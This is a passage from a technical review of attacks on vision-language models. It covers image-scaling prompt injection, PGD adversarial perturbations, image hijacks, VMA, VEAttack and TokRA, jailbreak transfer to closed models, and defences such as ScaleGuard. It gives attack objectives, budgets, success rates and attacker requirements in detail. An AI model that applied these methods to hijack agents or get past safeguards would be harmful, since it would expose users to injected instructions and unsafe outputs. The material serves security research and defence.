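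#### From reading to acting

In a separate test, two web agents visited pages that contained one of the images along with harmless buttons and buttons under the attacker's control. The table compares the images with the study's baseline:

| | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | Gemini 3 Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reported the instruction | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
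| Agent took a harmful action | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

The agents read the instruction far more often than at baseline but seldom acted on it. If each figure comes from 300 runs, one for each test image, Gemini took 12 harmful actions under attack, compared with 7 at baseline, and GPT-4o took 11, compared with 5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues say that the test does not show reliable control of an agent.

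#### Why ordinary filters fail and ScaleGuard helps

The defences against the older attack don't work against this one. Zhao and colleagues tried area scaling, a median filter, JPEG compression followed by area scaling, a blur and random masking on 100 images. The attack succeeded in 68% of cases without a defence and in 67% to 69% with one. Area scaling protects against Xiao and colleagues' attack because averaging dilutes the few altered pixels. In these images, the letters span many pixels and averaging removes the texture, so area scaling reveals the instruction just as the other methods do.

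Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, checks for the mismatch directly. It makes nine small copies of the image, using three resizing methods at each of three sizes, and uses a model to read the text in each copy and in the full-size version. If the small copies consistently contain text that the full-size version does not, ScaleGuard rejects the image.

On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Zhao and colleagues then let the attacker retrain the generator for one round on images the detector had missed. On 40 new images, success fell from 42.5% without ScaleGuard to 15.0% with it. ScaleGuard rejected only 27.5% of the retrained attack's images, down from 40.0% before retraining, but the retrained attack also succeeded less often without ScaleGuard. An attacker with more time could train for more than one round.

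These numbers come from a single open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and include partial matches as successes. When the researchers required an exact match, the attack on the first set succeeded in only 15.7% of cases without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. The defence helped under both definitions of success, but the size of the threat depends a good deal on which definition is used.

ScaleGuard did not reject any of the 70 ordinary images in the first test. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 4%, which would be a nuisance in a service that handles millions of images. The ordinary images were also matched to the attack images, so the test provides little evidence about scanned documents or photographs of distant signs, where text may be easier to read in one version than in another. The method also needs ten readings of every image, and Zhao and colleagues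 do not report how much time this adds.

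## Steering the model with small changes to many pixels

An adversarial perturbation is faint noise that the attacker calculates and adds to an image to make the model misdescribe it or write text the attacker chose. Unlike an image-scaling attack, it works even if the person and the model receive the same picture. For the methods in this section, the attacker needs the weights of the target model, or at least those of its vision encoder.

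### The objective

The attacker starts with an image x and a target t, such as a sentence that the model should write, and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise L(f(x + δ, q), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here f is the model and q is the user's question. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 4 steps is ε = 4/255 ≈ 0.016. The loss L shrinks as the model's output approaches the target.

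For a target text of K tokens, y_1 to y_K, the usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens:

L = −(1/K) Σ_k log p(y_k | x + δ, q, y_1, …, y_{k−1})

At each position, the attacker supplies the earlier tokens of the target, even if the model would have written different ones. A single run of the model then gives the loss for the whole target. For a long target to appear in full, each token's probability has to be very high. If the model samples its answer and gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, the full text appears 35% of the time. At 0.99, it appears 90% of the time.

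The attacker rarely knows the user's question. One remedy is to add up the loss over many plausible questions, so that the same image works for most of them.

### Projected gradient descent

Unlike resizing, a VLM is not linear, so a standard solver can't guarantee the best solution, and there are far too many possibilities to try them all. With a budget of 4 steps in either direction, each of a pixel's three color values has up to nine options, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has up to 9^150,528 permitted versions, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

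The attacker therefore follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, calculates all 150,528 rates in one backward pass through the model. Developers use the gradient to adjust the model's weights during training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

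Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method from research on image classifiers, repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the current image and calculate the loss.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or left the valid range, to the nearest permitted value.

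As a formula, with x_k for the image after k rounds,

x_{k+1} = Π[x_k − α · sign(∇L(x_k))]

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and Π is the projection, the correction in step 4. With a budget of 4, a pixel value that starts at 120 stays between 116 and 124. At the end, the attacker rounds all values to whole numbers so that an ordinary image file can store them.

PGD usually finds a good solution rather than the best one. If it fails, a perturbation that works may still exist, so a low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

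### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the score in one direction, and it moves by

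Δ = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. Take the 150,528 inputs of a 224-by-224-pixel image, weights of average size 0.001 and a budget of 4/255. Each input contributes less than 0.00002, but together they shift the score by about 2.36.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is ε · m · √n, or about 0.006. Aligned changes therefore produce a shift √n ≈ 388 times as large as random ones, whatever the value of ε. For an image of 896 by 896 pixels, the factor is 1,552. This is why a model can work despite considerable camera noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern an attacker has calculated.

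If the score is the logarithm of the odds of a particular answer, a shift of 2.36 multiplies those odds by about 10.6, which raises a probability of 20% to 73%. The random changes raise the same 20% to about 20.1%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε instead of many small ones. For a truly linear model, that step is the most damaging change within the budget. The attack raised a simple linear classifier's error rate in distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was a quarter of the brightness range, far more than 4 brightness steps, but people can still read digits altered this much.

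### Where the linear picture fails

Many deep networks consist of linear operations joined by simple switches, so they are linear only in pieces, and the slope changes when an input crosses a switching point. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly where these changes occur along a line from one image to another. In practice, an image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces, although the linear explanation predicts that they lie in the same one. The line towards the adversarial image also crossed more switching points than a line in a random direction.

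The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. A weaker version could still hold, in which many small contributions add up even though the slope keeps changing. But the slope at the original image would then be an unreliable guide to what happens at the edge of the budget, which is a good reason for PGD to recalculate it after every small step.

Other explanations concern why a trained network has such weak points at all. Gorton and Lewis (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that none is generally accepted.

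In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the data. Images contain patterns that people do not perceive, which the researchers call non-robust features. These patterns predict the right label well, but a tiny change to the image can destroy or reverse them. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

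Two papers object to that result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are truly useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some adversarial examples use non-robust features but argues that others are "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

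Gorton and Lewis instead look for an explanation in how the network stores features. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 feature directions at right angles to each other. Networks appear to store many more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once, because each active feature only faintly activates the ones it overlaps with. But an attacker can activate many features together, so that their faint effects on a target feature add up. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The arithmetic resembles that of the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

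To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. They increased superposition by making the features rarer in the data, and the networks became more vulnerable, except for a dip where features had formed opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples, a defence, reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. The evidence supports superposition as one cause of vulnerability but cannot show that it is the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise finds superposition sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

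The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that a network trained on adversarial examples loses its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The features that the networks lost did overlap with others more than the features they kept.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a geometric explanation of why such small changes work. The set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class has vastly more dimensions than the set of natural images that people see as belonging to it. An ordinary photograph of a dog may therefore be very close to images that the network classifies as "cat", differing from them in ways that mean nothing to a person.

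An attacker does not have to know which explanation is right, because PGD uses only the gradient. But the explanation matters to developers. If the weakness comes from blind spots in one set of weights, retraining might move them. If it comes from useful patterns, or from the way a network fits many features into little space, removing the weakness would probably make the model less capable.

### Attacking what the model sees or what it writes

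An attacker can calculate the loss from the model's output tokens or from the encoder's features. The first method compares the model's text with the target text, so the gradient has to pass back through the language model, the projection and the encoder. The second compares the encoder's vectors with those of another image and doesn't involve the language model.

The feature attack takes much less computation than the output attack because it uses only the encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open VLMs that Zini and colleagues attacked. The attacker also doesn't need to guess the user's question, because the encoder's vectors don't depend on it. But the target has to be something an image can show. An output attack can target any text, including a tool call, though the resulting image may work only for questions like those the attacker used to compute it.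 An attacker could in principle combine these advantages by using a picture of a written instruction as the target image, but Zini and colleagues used ordinary photographs.

A feature attack can also have no target and only push the vectors away from their original values. This is far easier than steering the model toward a particular description, because almost any displacement spoils the original one. With a budget of about 13 steps, Zini and colleagues made all four models misdescribe an image in at least 93% of cases. When they paired images at random and tried to make the model describe a particular other image, they succeeded in 41% of cases on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. It is therefore hard to judge an attacker's control from a success rate without knowing whether the attack had a target.

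### The first attacks on VLMs

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) tried to hide instructions in images for LLaVA and PandaGPT, two early open models. Writing the instruction on the image did not work because these models were poor at reading text in images. They then tried to make the image's vectors match those of the written instruction. This also failed, because the image encoder and the language model's text vectors were trained separately, and images and text occupy different regions of the vector space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

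Optimising the output tokens did work. The researchers made the model begin its answer by stating that it would follow a certain instruction. Chatbots process the earlier conversation along with each new question, so the model followed that instruction in later answers. It could still discuss the picture correctly. However, the user could see the instruction in the first answer, and the researchers set no limit on the size of the perturbation. They presented individual examples but no success rates.

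A few months later, in *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured such attacks systematically on a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. They optimised each image over a large set of user requests and tested it on held-out requests. The table shows three of their attacks. The first was meant to make the model write one fixed sentence, character for character. The second was meant to make it write a well-formed email command containing the user's own text, although no email tool was connected. The third was meant to make it answer questions as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

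| Budget (steps out of 255) | Fixed sentence | User's text in an email command | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Example answers would have done little to guide the search for an image that conveys the false fact, because the location of the Eiffel Tower doesn't affect the answer to most questions. Bailey and colleagues instead recorded the probabilities that the model gave to every possible next token when a written prompt stated the false fact, and optimised the image to reproduce them. The method worked only with large changes to the image. The abstract mentions success rates above 80% for all attack types and "only small image perturbations", but the false-fact attack never achieved both at once. The test also had only 20 questions, so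 each answer changed the success rate by 5 percentage points.

None of the fixed-sentence images made for LLaVA worked on BLIP-2, another open model, so these results say nothing about closed models.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than text

Attackers can also search for text that forces a certain output, but a gradient helps them less there because it predicts the effect of very small changes, which text does not allow. Replacing one token with another moves the input from one vector to a distant one, so the attacker has to try many replacements to find one that helps. Pixel values can all change at once by small amounts. Image files store them as whole numbers, but rounding shifts a value by at most half a step, which matters little under a budget of 4 steps.

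Bailey and colleagues compared their images with the strongest text attack of the time, which adds a nonsensical string to the user's request. The text attack made the model output the fixed sentence in 13.5% of cases, compared with 99% for an image with a budget of 8 steps, and never made it output a correct email command. The results were closer when the goal was to make the model comply with a harmful request. The text attack succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the image attack at 4 steps and 92% at 8.

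The comparison put the text attack at a disadvantage. Most of the outputs counted as failures on the fixed sentence did contain the sentence, followed by extra words. Bailey and colleagues also limited the text attack to 32 tokens, which they describe as the number that LLaVA uses for an image. But the images were apparently 224 pixels wide, since a 60-by-60-pixel square covered 7% of them, and the encoder uses patches 14 pixels wide. That gives 256 patches, so the image attack probably had eight times as many tokens.

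*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compared the effects of text and image changes that were not chosen by an attacker. Adding random noise to the image changed the output probabilities more than replacing words in the question with synonyms. This fits the argument, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of two attacks, because there is no obvious way to decide how much noise equals one synonym.

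### VMA: choosing the model's exact words

When Wang and colleagues tried ordinary PGD on LLaVA, they could not control its output precisely. They blame the long chain of token probabilities, in which errors build up, and the projection, which abruptly cuts off movement at the edge of the budget. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA) replaces the projection with a smooth function:

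pixel value = lower limit + σ(z) · (upper limit − lower limit)

Because the function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the attacker can change z freely and the pixel value stays within the budget. VMA also averages recent gradients so that one misleading gradient has less effect. In a test on the open model Phi-3, the two changes together raised the success rate from 71% to 96% and cut the average number of rounds from 104 to 26.

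In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested combinations of five questions, ten images and ten target texts on four open models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. The models produced the target text in roughly 90% of cases, ranging from 78% to 100% by model and question. The paper does not state the budget for this experiment. The rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five questions, which may be a copying error.

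Other experiments do give budgets, mostly 4, 8 and 16 steps. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. When the goal was to make Phi-3 perform a different task from the one the user had asked for, GPT-4o counted 81% of cases as successes even with unaltered images, so a perturbation of 4 steps raised the rate by only 17 percentage points, to 98%. Tests with low success rates on unaltered images are more convincing. At 4 steps, VMA made the models deny that an object in the picture was there in at least 98.9% of cases, compared with at most 6.7% for unaltered images. It made them refuse harmless questions in 88% to 97% of cases, up from less than 1%.

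VMA can also suppress the token that ends an answer. With a budget of 4 steps, the models kept writing until they reached the 10,000-token limit in more than 70% of attempts, and the average computing time rose at least 200-fold. An attacker could use such images to run up a service's costs.

The attack needs full access to the model and transfers poorly to models with a different architecture. Longer target texts are harder to produce, judging by the probabilities for a ten-token target. The paper shows a few images that mislead LLaVA about a fact even when the user rephrases the question, but these images use 16 steps and the paper reports no success rate for them.

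### VEAttack: disrupting the encoder

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses only the vision encoder and has no target. It alters the image so that its vectors point as far as possible from their original directions.

The attack's effect depends on which vectors it targets. CLIP, the encoder in many open VLMs, produces one vector for each patch and one that summarises the whole image. Earlier attacks often targeted the summary vector, but the language model usually receives only the patch vectors. On LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, attacking the summary vector at 4 steps reduced the image-caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors reduced it to 7.1.

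Mei and colleagues also prove that the damage has to reach the language model if the projection is a single matrix that does not flatten any direction completely:

change in the image tokens ≥ s × change in the encoder's vectors

Here s is the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The inequality guarantees that the image tokens change, but not that the answer does. For that, the researchers ran the attack on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo, using 500 images per test. They measured how far the models' average scores fell:

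| Task | Unaltered images | Budget of 2 steps | Budget of 4 steps | Fall at 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs (COCO) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions about images (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

Two steps were enough to cause most of the damage, and people mostly missed changes of that size in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment. The models' scores fell less on general questions. Mei and colleagues found that the models attended more to the user's words when answering these questions than when describing a photograph. A model can also guess the answers to many of these questions without the picture, so part of the remaining score may not reflect vision.

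A stronger attack through the whole model reduced LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA score to zero, compared with 10.1 for VEAttack. But it took an estimated 38 hours for the full test set, while VEAttack took under 7. VEAttack's images also work for any task, whereas an attack optimised on captions did little harm to answers about images, and vice versa.

VEAttack does not let the attacker choose what the model writes. The attack would be enough to stop a content filter from recognising what an image shows, but not to make an agent send an email. Mei and colleagues tested transfer to other encoders only with budgets of 8 and 16 steps, and they did not study defences.

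### Replacing what the model sees with 4 steps or less

Image hijacks and VMA could force chosen words at 4 steps, but attacks that make a VLM see a different, chosen picture had limited success at such small budgets, so VLMs looked robust against them. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, from September 2026, attributes the limited success to weak attacks. Its method, TokRA, makes every image token of the altered picture resemble the token at the same position in a second, target picture. On Qwen3-VL, it does this for both the encoder's main output and the three additional sets of features that enter the language model's early layers, which together are everything the language model receives from the picture. TokRA also includes the model's preprocessing in the gradient calculation, so it can optimise the pixel values of the original file.

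The researchers tested 469 pairs of photographs, such as a dog as the source and a cat as the target. They count a replacement as complete only if the model names the target as the main object, confirms that it is present and denies that the source is. The model answers each question in a separate conversation. The table also shows how often the model confirmed the target, whatever it said about the source:

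| Budget (steps out of 255) | Qwen2.5-VL, complete | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed | Qwen3-VL, complete | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 38.8% | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 33.0% | 79.5% | 38.2% | 80.6% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 96.4% | 64.4% | 98.3% |

At 4 steps, Qwen3-VL confirmed an object that was not in the original photograph four times out of five, but in about half of those cases it still recognised something of the original. The models often merged the original and target pictures into one plausible scene. In one example, Qwen3-VL described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original. Someone reading such a description would see no hint that anything is wrong, even when the attack counts as a failure.

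For comparison, the researchers ran an output attack that made the model name the target. Its rate of complete replacements stayed at about 24% from 4 to 16 steps, while TokRA's rose to 72%. The output attack often got the model to name the target but seldom to deny the source, because its loss did not include the source. The researchers optimised it for only one question, with just the object's name as the target output. Using many questions, as Bailey and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap.

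The results suggest that earlier success rates were low partly because the searches were weak. Zini and colleagues steered a small Qwen2.5-VL model in only 9% of cases with a budget of about 13 steps, while TokRA completely replaced the content in 33% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL with a budget of 4 steps. The studies used different image pairs and judged success differently, so the rates are not directly comparable, but TokRA succeeded more often despite a demanding criterion and less than a third of the budget.

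Videos needed even smaller changes than photographs. When each pixel value could change by at most one, TokRA completely replaced the content in 35.9% of 128 video pairs. Under the same limit, it almost never did so with photographs. The videos came from a different dataset, which may account for some of the difference. The attack alters only the frames the attacker expects the model to sample, so a service that samples at a different rate could pick unaltered frames.

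A single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all the answers, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ones. On LLaVA-1.5, TokRA did not converge within the allowed number of rounds, so they report no success rate for that model. They also did not test whether the altered images work on other models or after compression or resizing. Websites and messaging apps routinely recompress pictures, which can change pixel values by several steps, as much as the entire perturbation. The 4-step figure therefore applies to steering a known model that receives the file exactly as the attacker saved it. Without those conditions, an attacker would probably need larger pixel changes.

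## What the attacker must know and control

How realistic an attack is depends on who carries it out, how much of the image they control, how the image reaches the model, and what they can learn about the model beforehand. For example, an attacker needs the vision encoder's weights and a way to deliver the file unaltered to replace what a VLM sees with a 4-step change in pixel values, but needs neither to hide a picture behind transparency.

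### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who adds an image to a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. An indirect prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, who prepares an image that the user or their agent comes across while doing something else.

Attacks built for jailbreaking often fail when the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. A jailbreaker does not care whether the answer fits the picture, but someone who asks about a share-price chart and gets an unrelated rant will notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimised images so that the model would answer questions about the picture sensibly while following a hidden instruction, such as putting a positive spin on a falling price. On open models, this worked about as well as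 giving the same instruction in writing, and occasionally better. For example, LLaVA did not follow a written instruction to talk like Harry Potter, but it did when the instruction was encoded in the image perturbation.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for a third-party attack. The user has asked for something specific, such as the contents of one field on a form. The attacker controls the image but not the question, the system's instructions or the list of tools, and has no access to the weights. The image must make the model do something else that the attacker has chosen. Most earlier attacks that Chen and colleagues reviewed drop at least one of these conditions. Nagaraja and colleagues, for example, gave the model no user question that could compete with the hidden text.

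Success rates from jailbreak tests are a poor measure of the danger to users from a third party's images. A jailbreaker can word the request to suit the image, try again after a refusal and keep the best answer. A third party can test the image beforehand from their own account, but usually can't choose the victim's question or see the result.

People sometimes perturb an image to defend it. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) mentions website owners who want to stop automated scraping and people who want to protect photographs of their faces. These defenders face the same technical problem as an attacker, because they don't know which model will process the image.

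### How much of the image, and by what route

An attacker who emails an image as an attachment controls every pixel, the dimensions and the transparency channel, while one who places an advertisement on a web page controls only a rectangle in an agent's screenshot. The browser blends any transparent pixels with the page before the screenshot is taken, so a picture hidden in the colour channels never reaches the model. The attacker also can't be sure where on the screen the rectangle will appear. This makes it hard to line up its pixels with the points that the resizing software samples, but it doesn't stop readable text from working.

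Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to plant images in web pages, social media posts and personal messages. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues, writing for Cisco, add dialog boxes and document previews for desktop agents, receipts for agents that process claims, and printed text for robots with cameras. When the model receives its images from a camera, the attacker controls a physical object rather than pixel values. Distance, lighting and the lens would probably obscure a perturbation of a few steps in pixel value, but large lettering can remain readable.

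### Knowledge, queries and computing

Attacks differ most in how much the attacker must know about the model's weights. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which forces a preset answer whatever the user asks, assumes complete knowledge of the model. Zini and colleagues needed only the vision encoder, and many models use one that anyone can download. For an image-scaling attack, the attacker must know the resizing method and the final size, which Trail of Bits worked out from test patterns. To forge a tool call, the attacker needs the tool's exact name and arguments, which are easy to find for widely used software but much harder to find for a company's internal tools.

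An attacker who can query the target can do without some of this knowledge. Chen and colleagues write a line of visible text on the image, have one language model suggest new wordings, try each on the target and have another model score the answers. Pixel values are harder to adjust through queries. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses SPSA. In its standard form, this method makes two copies of the image with opposite random changes, compares the model's scores for them and moves the image towards the better copy. The search needs many queries because each comparison gives only one number and even a small image has more than 100,000 values to adjust. It also needs a numerical score, which a chat window doesn't provide. The paper tests limits of 16, 32 and 64 steps, as well as no limit, on three small open models.

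Computing power is rarely the obstacle. Shahgir and colleagues report that PRAFAttack, one of the strongest attacks that rely on transfer, takes 57 trillion calculations per image, and that M-Attack-V2 takes 1,366 trillion. A high-end gaming graphics card can in theory perform roughly 80 trillion per second, so even M-Attack-V2 should take minutes at most. Shahgir and colleagues also trained a small network, SPARK, that generates a perturbation directly with about 0.4 trillion calculations. They published its weights, so someone can use it without knowing how to build such an attack.

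The table lists the minimum requirements for each mechanism, roughly in order of how much the attacker must know:

| Mechanism | Control over the image | Knowledge | Queries to the target | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture hidden by transparency | The whole file | None of the model; a guess at the viewer's background | None | Laptop |
| Faint text | One even area | None of the model | None | Image editor |
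| Visible text, reworded by trial | One line | For a tool call, the tool's name and arguments | Repeated | Access to other language models |
| Image scaling | The whole image and its size | Resizing method and final size | Test images, if these are unknown | Laptop |
| Perturbation found by queries | The whole image | A score for each answer | Many | Modest |
| Perturbation that transfers a wrong description | The whole image | Several open encoders | None | Graphics card |
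| Perturbation of a few steps that replaces what the model sees | The whole image, delivered unaltered | Weights of the encoder and projection | None | Graphics card |
| Perturbation that forces exact output | The whole image, delivered unaltered | All the weights and likely user questions | None | Graphics card that can hold the whole model |

### Do secret weights protect closed models?

The companies behind the leading commercial models keep the weights secret. This can protect only against perturbations, because an attacker needs the weights to calculate the gradient used to make them. Attacks that use transparency, faint text or resizing don't require the weights. The attack on Gemini CLI got a closed model to make a tool call without any knowledge of its weights. Even perturbations remain possible if the attacker can build the image on an open surrogate model and have it work on the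 closed one.

The best evidence that image attacks are hard to transfer between models comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They worked with more than 40 open VLMs and optimised images to make the models comply with harmful requests. An image optimised on one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 rounds, but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two shared a vision encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

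Attacks did transfer between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four VLMs that had started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image built on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the same model scored about 40% with the image and 30% without it. But an image built on eight close relatives of a target at once worked almost as well on the target as on those eight models. The exception was a target trained in two stages instead of one, where the image had no effect.

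The result probably gives little reassurance to a company whose secret model is a lightly retrained version of an open one, since an attacker could collect or train several other versions of that open model. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that they do not rule out transferable attacks.

#### Why these images fail to transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation. Two networks can give the same answers while storing information in different internal coordinates. Suppose network A multiplies its internal vector by weights w to get its output, and network B uses the same vectors after a rotation. An attacker who adds δ to the internal vector changes the outputs by

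A: w · δ

B: w · Qδ

where Q depends on the rotation. If the rotation is random, the effect on B is on average √(2/(πH)) times the size of the effect on A, where H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096 that is about 1.2%, and half the time it points the wrong way. A change to the original input, by contrast, has the same effect on both networks.

In tests by Gupta and colleagues, image jailbreaks built on one VLM worked on another only when the two models' projected vectors were closely aligned. Text jailbreaks built on two VLMs had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% on 14 others. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects the language model inside a VLM more like a change to its internal vectors than like an ordinary input, because image tokens enter the model directly and each VLM learns its own projection.

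#### Later replies

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, got better results with a single surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They randomly moved, rotated and rescaled the image during optimisation, penalised pixel-level noise, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The average success rate on one set of harmful requests was 52% across five other open models, compared with 6% without an attack.

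The effect on closed models was smaller. The rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are small models, and the percentages suggest only about 50 requests for each, so the gains are five to seven extra answers per model. The method also adds wording to the user's request, which a third party could not do, and this wording raises success on some models even without the image. Cui and colleagues did not try to make the image inconspicuous, and it contains visible shapes that resemble letters.

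*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images built on an open model can get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its method adds a loss term that approximates how models in general refuse or comply. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) had less success with a more selective attack, in which an image changes the answers to only certain prompts. Most of the usual techniques for improving transfer from its surrogate, BLIP-2, to three related open models helped little, although a different loss function nearly doubled the transfer rate. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding now has exceptions, but jailbreak images are still much less effective on a model the attacker has not used.

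### Wrong descriptions do transfer

An attacker has an easier task if the model only has to mistake one thing for another. The usual method is to find a perturbation that makes the image resemble a target picture t to several open encoders E_1 to E_M at once:

maximise (1/M) Σ_i similarity(E_i(x + δ), E_i(t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If four encoders with different designs all represent an altered picture of a dog as similar to a cat, a fifth is likely to do the same, since all of them learned to recognise similar things. The attack also doesn't depend on how a particular language model processes its image tokens, which Gupta and colleagues identify as the obstacle.

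*V-Attack*, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses this approach to change a single object and leave the rest of the scene alone. In the encoder's attention layers, each patch of the image passes on a vector called its value. Nie and colleagues found that these vectors describe their own patch more precisely than the encoder's final output, which mixes in the rest of the picture. Their method finds the patches whose values match a word such as "dog" and pushes those values towards "cat", using three versions of the open encoder CLIP.

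The table shows results on closed models for V-Attack and for two attacks that replace the description of the whole picture. All three used a budget of 16 steps.

| Attack | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Attack (average score from 0 to 1) | GPT-5: 0.53 | Claude 4: 0.26 | Gemini 2.5: 0.45 |
| M-Attack-V2 (success rate) | GPT-6.1 Sol: 61% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 97% | – |
| PRAFAttack, starting from SPARK's perturbation (success rate) | GPT-6.1 Sol: 37% | Claude Opus 5.5: 72% | Gemini 4 Argon: 51% |

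V-Attack's scores count a partial change as half a success, so they are not success rates. An average of 0.53 could mean that the attack fully succeeded on 53% of images and failed on the rest, or fully succeeded on 7% and partly on all the others. These scores are for captions, and when Nie and colleagues asked specific questions about the object instead, they fell to 0.41 for GPT-5 and 0.22 for Claude 4. The paper's headline improvement of 36% over earlier methods is a relative gain that matches the results for questions. The gain for captions is 26%.

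The two success rates for GPT-6.1 Sol also show how much measured success depends on the test. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tested M-Attack-V2 on 100 pairs of pictures and used GPT-6.1 Sol itself as the judge. Shahgir and colleagues used 1,000 pairs and a different judge. Under a stricter criterion, which required the description to match every keyword of the target picture, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models often named roughly the right thing but rarely gave all the details.

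Attacks work much better when the attacker knows which image encoder the target uses. When Nie and colleagues built attack images using only the encoder that LLaVA uses, the caption score was 0.55 on LLaVA, 0.28 on InternVL and 0.21 on DeepSeek-VL. A company that builds a closed model around a public encoder therefore loses some of the protection of secret weights.

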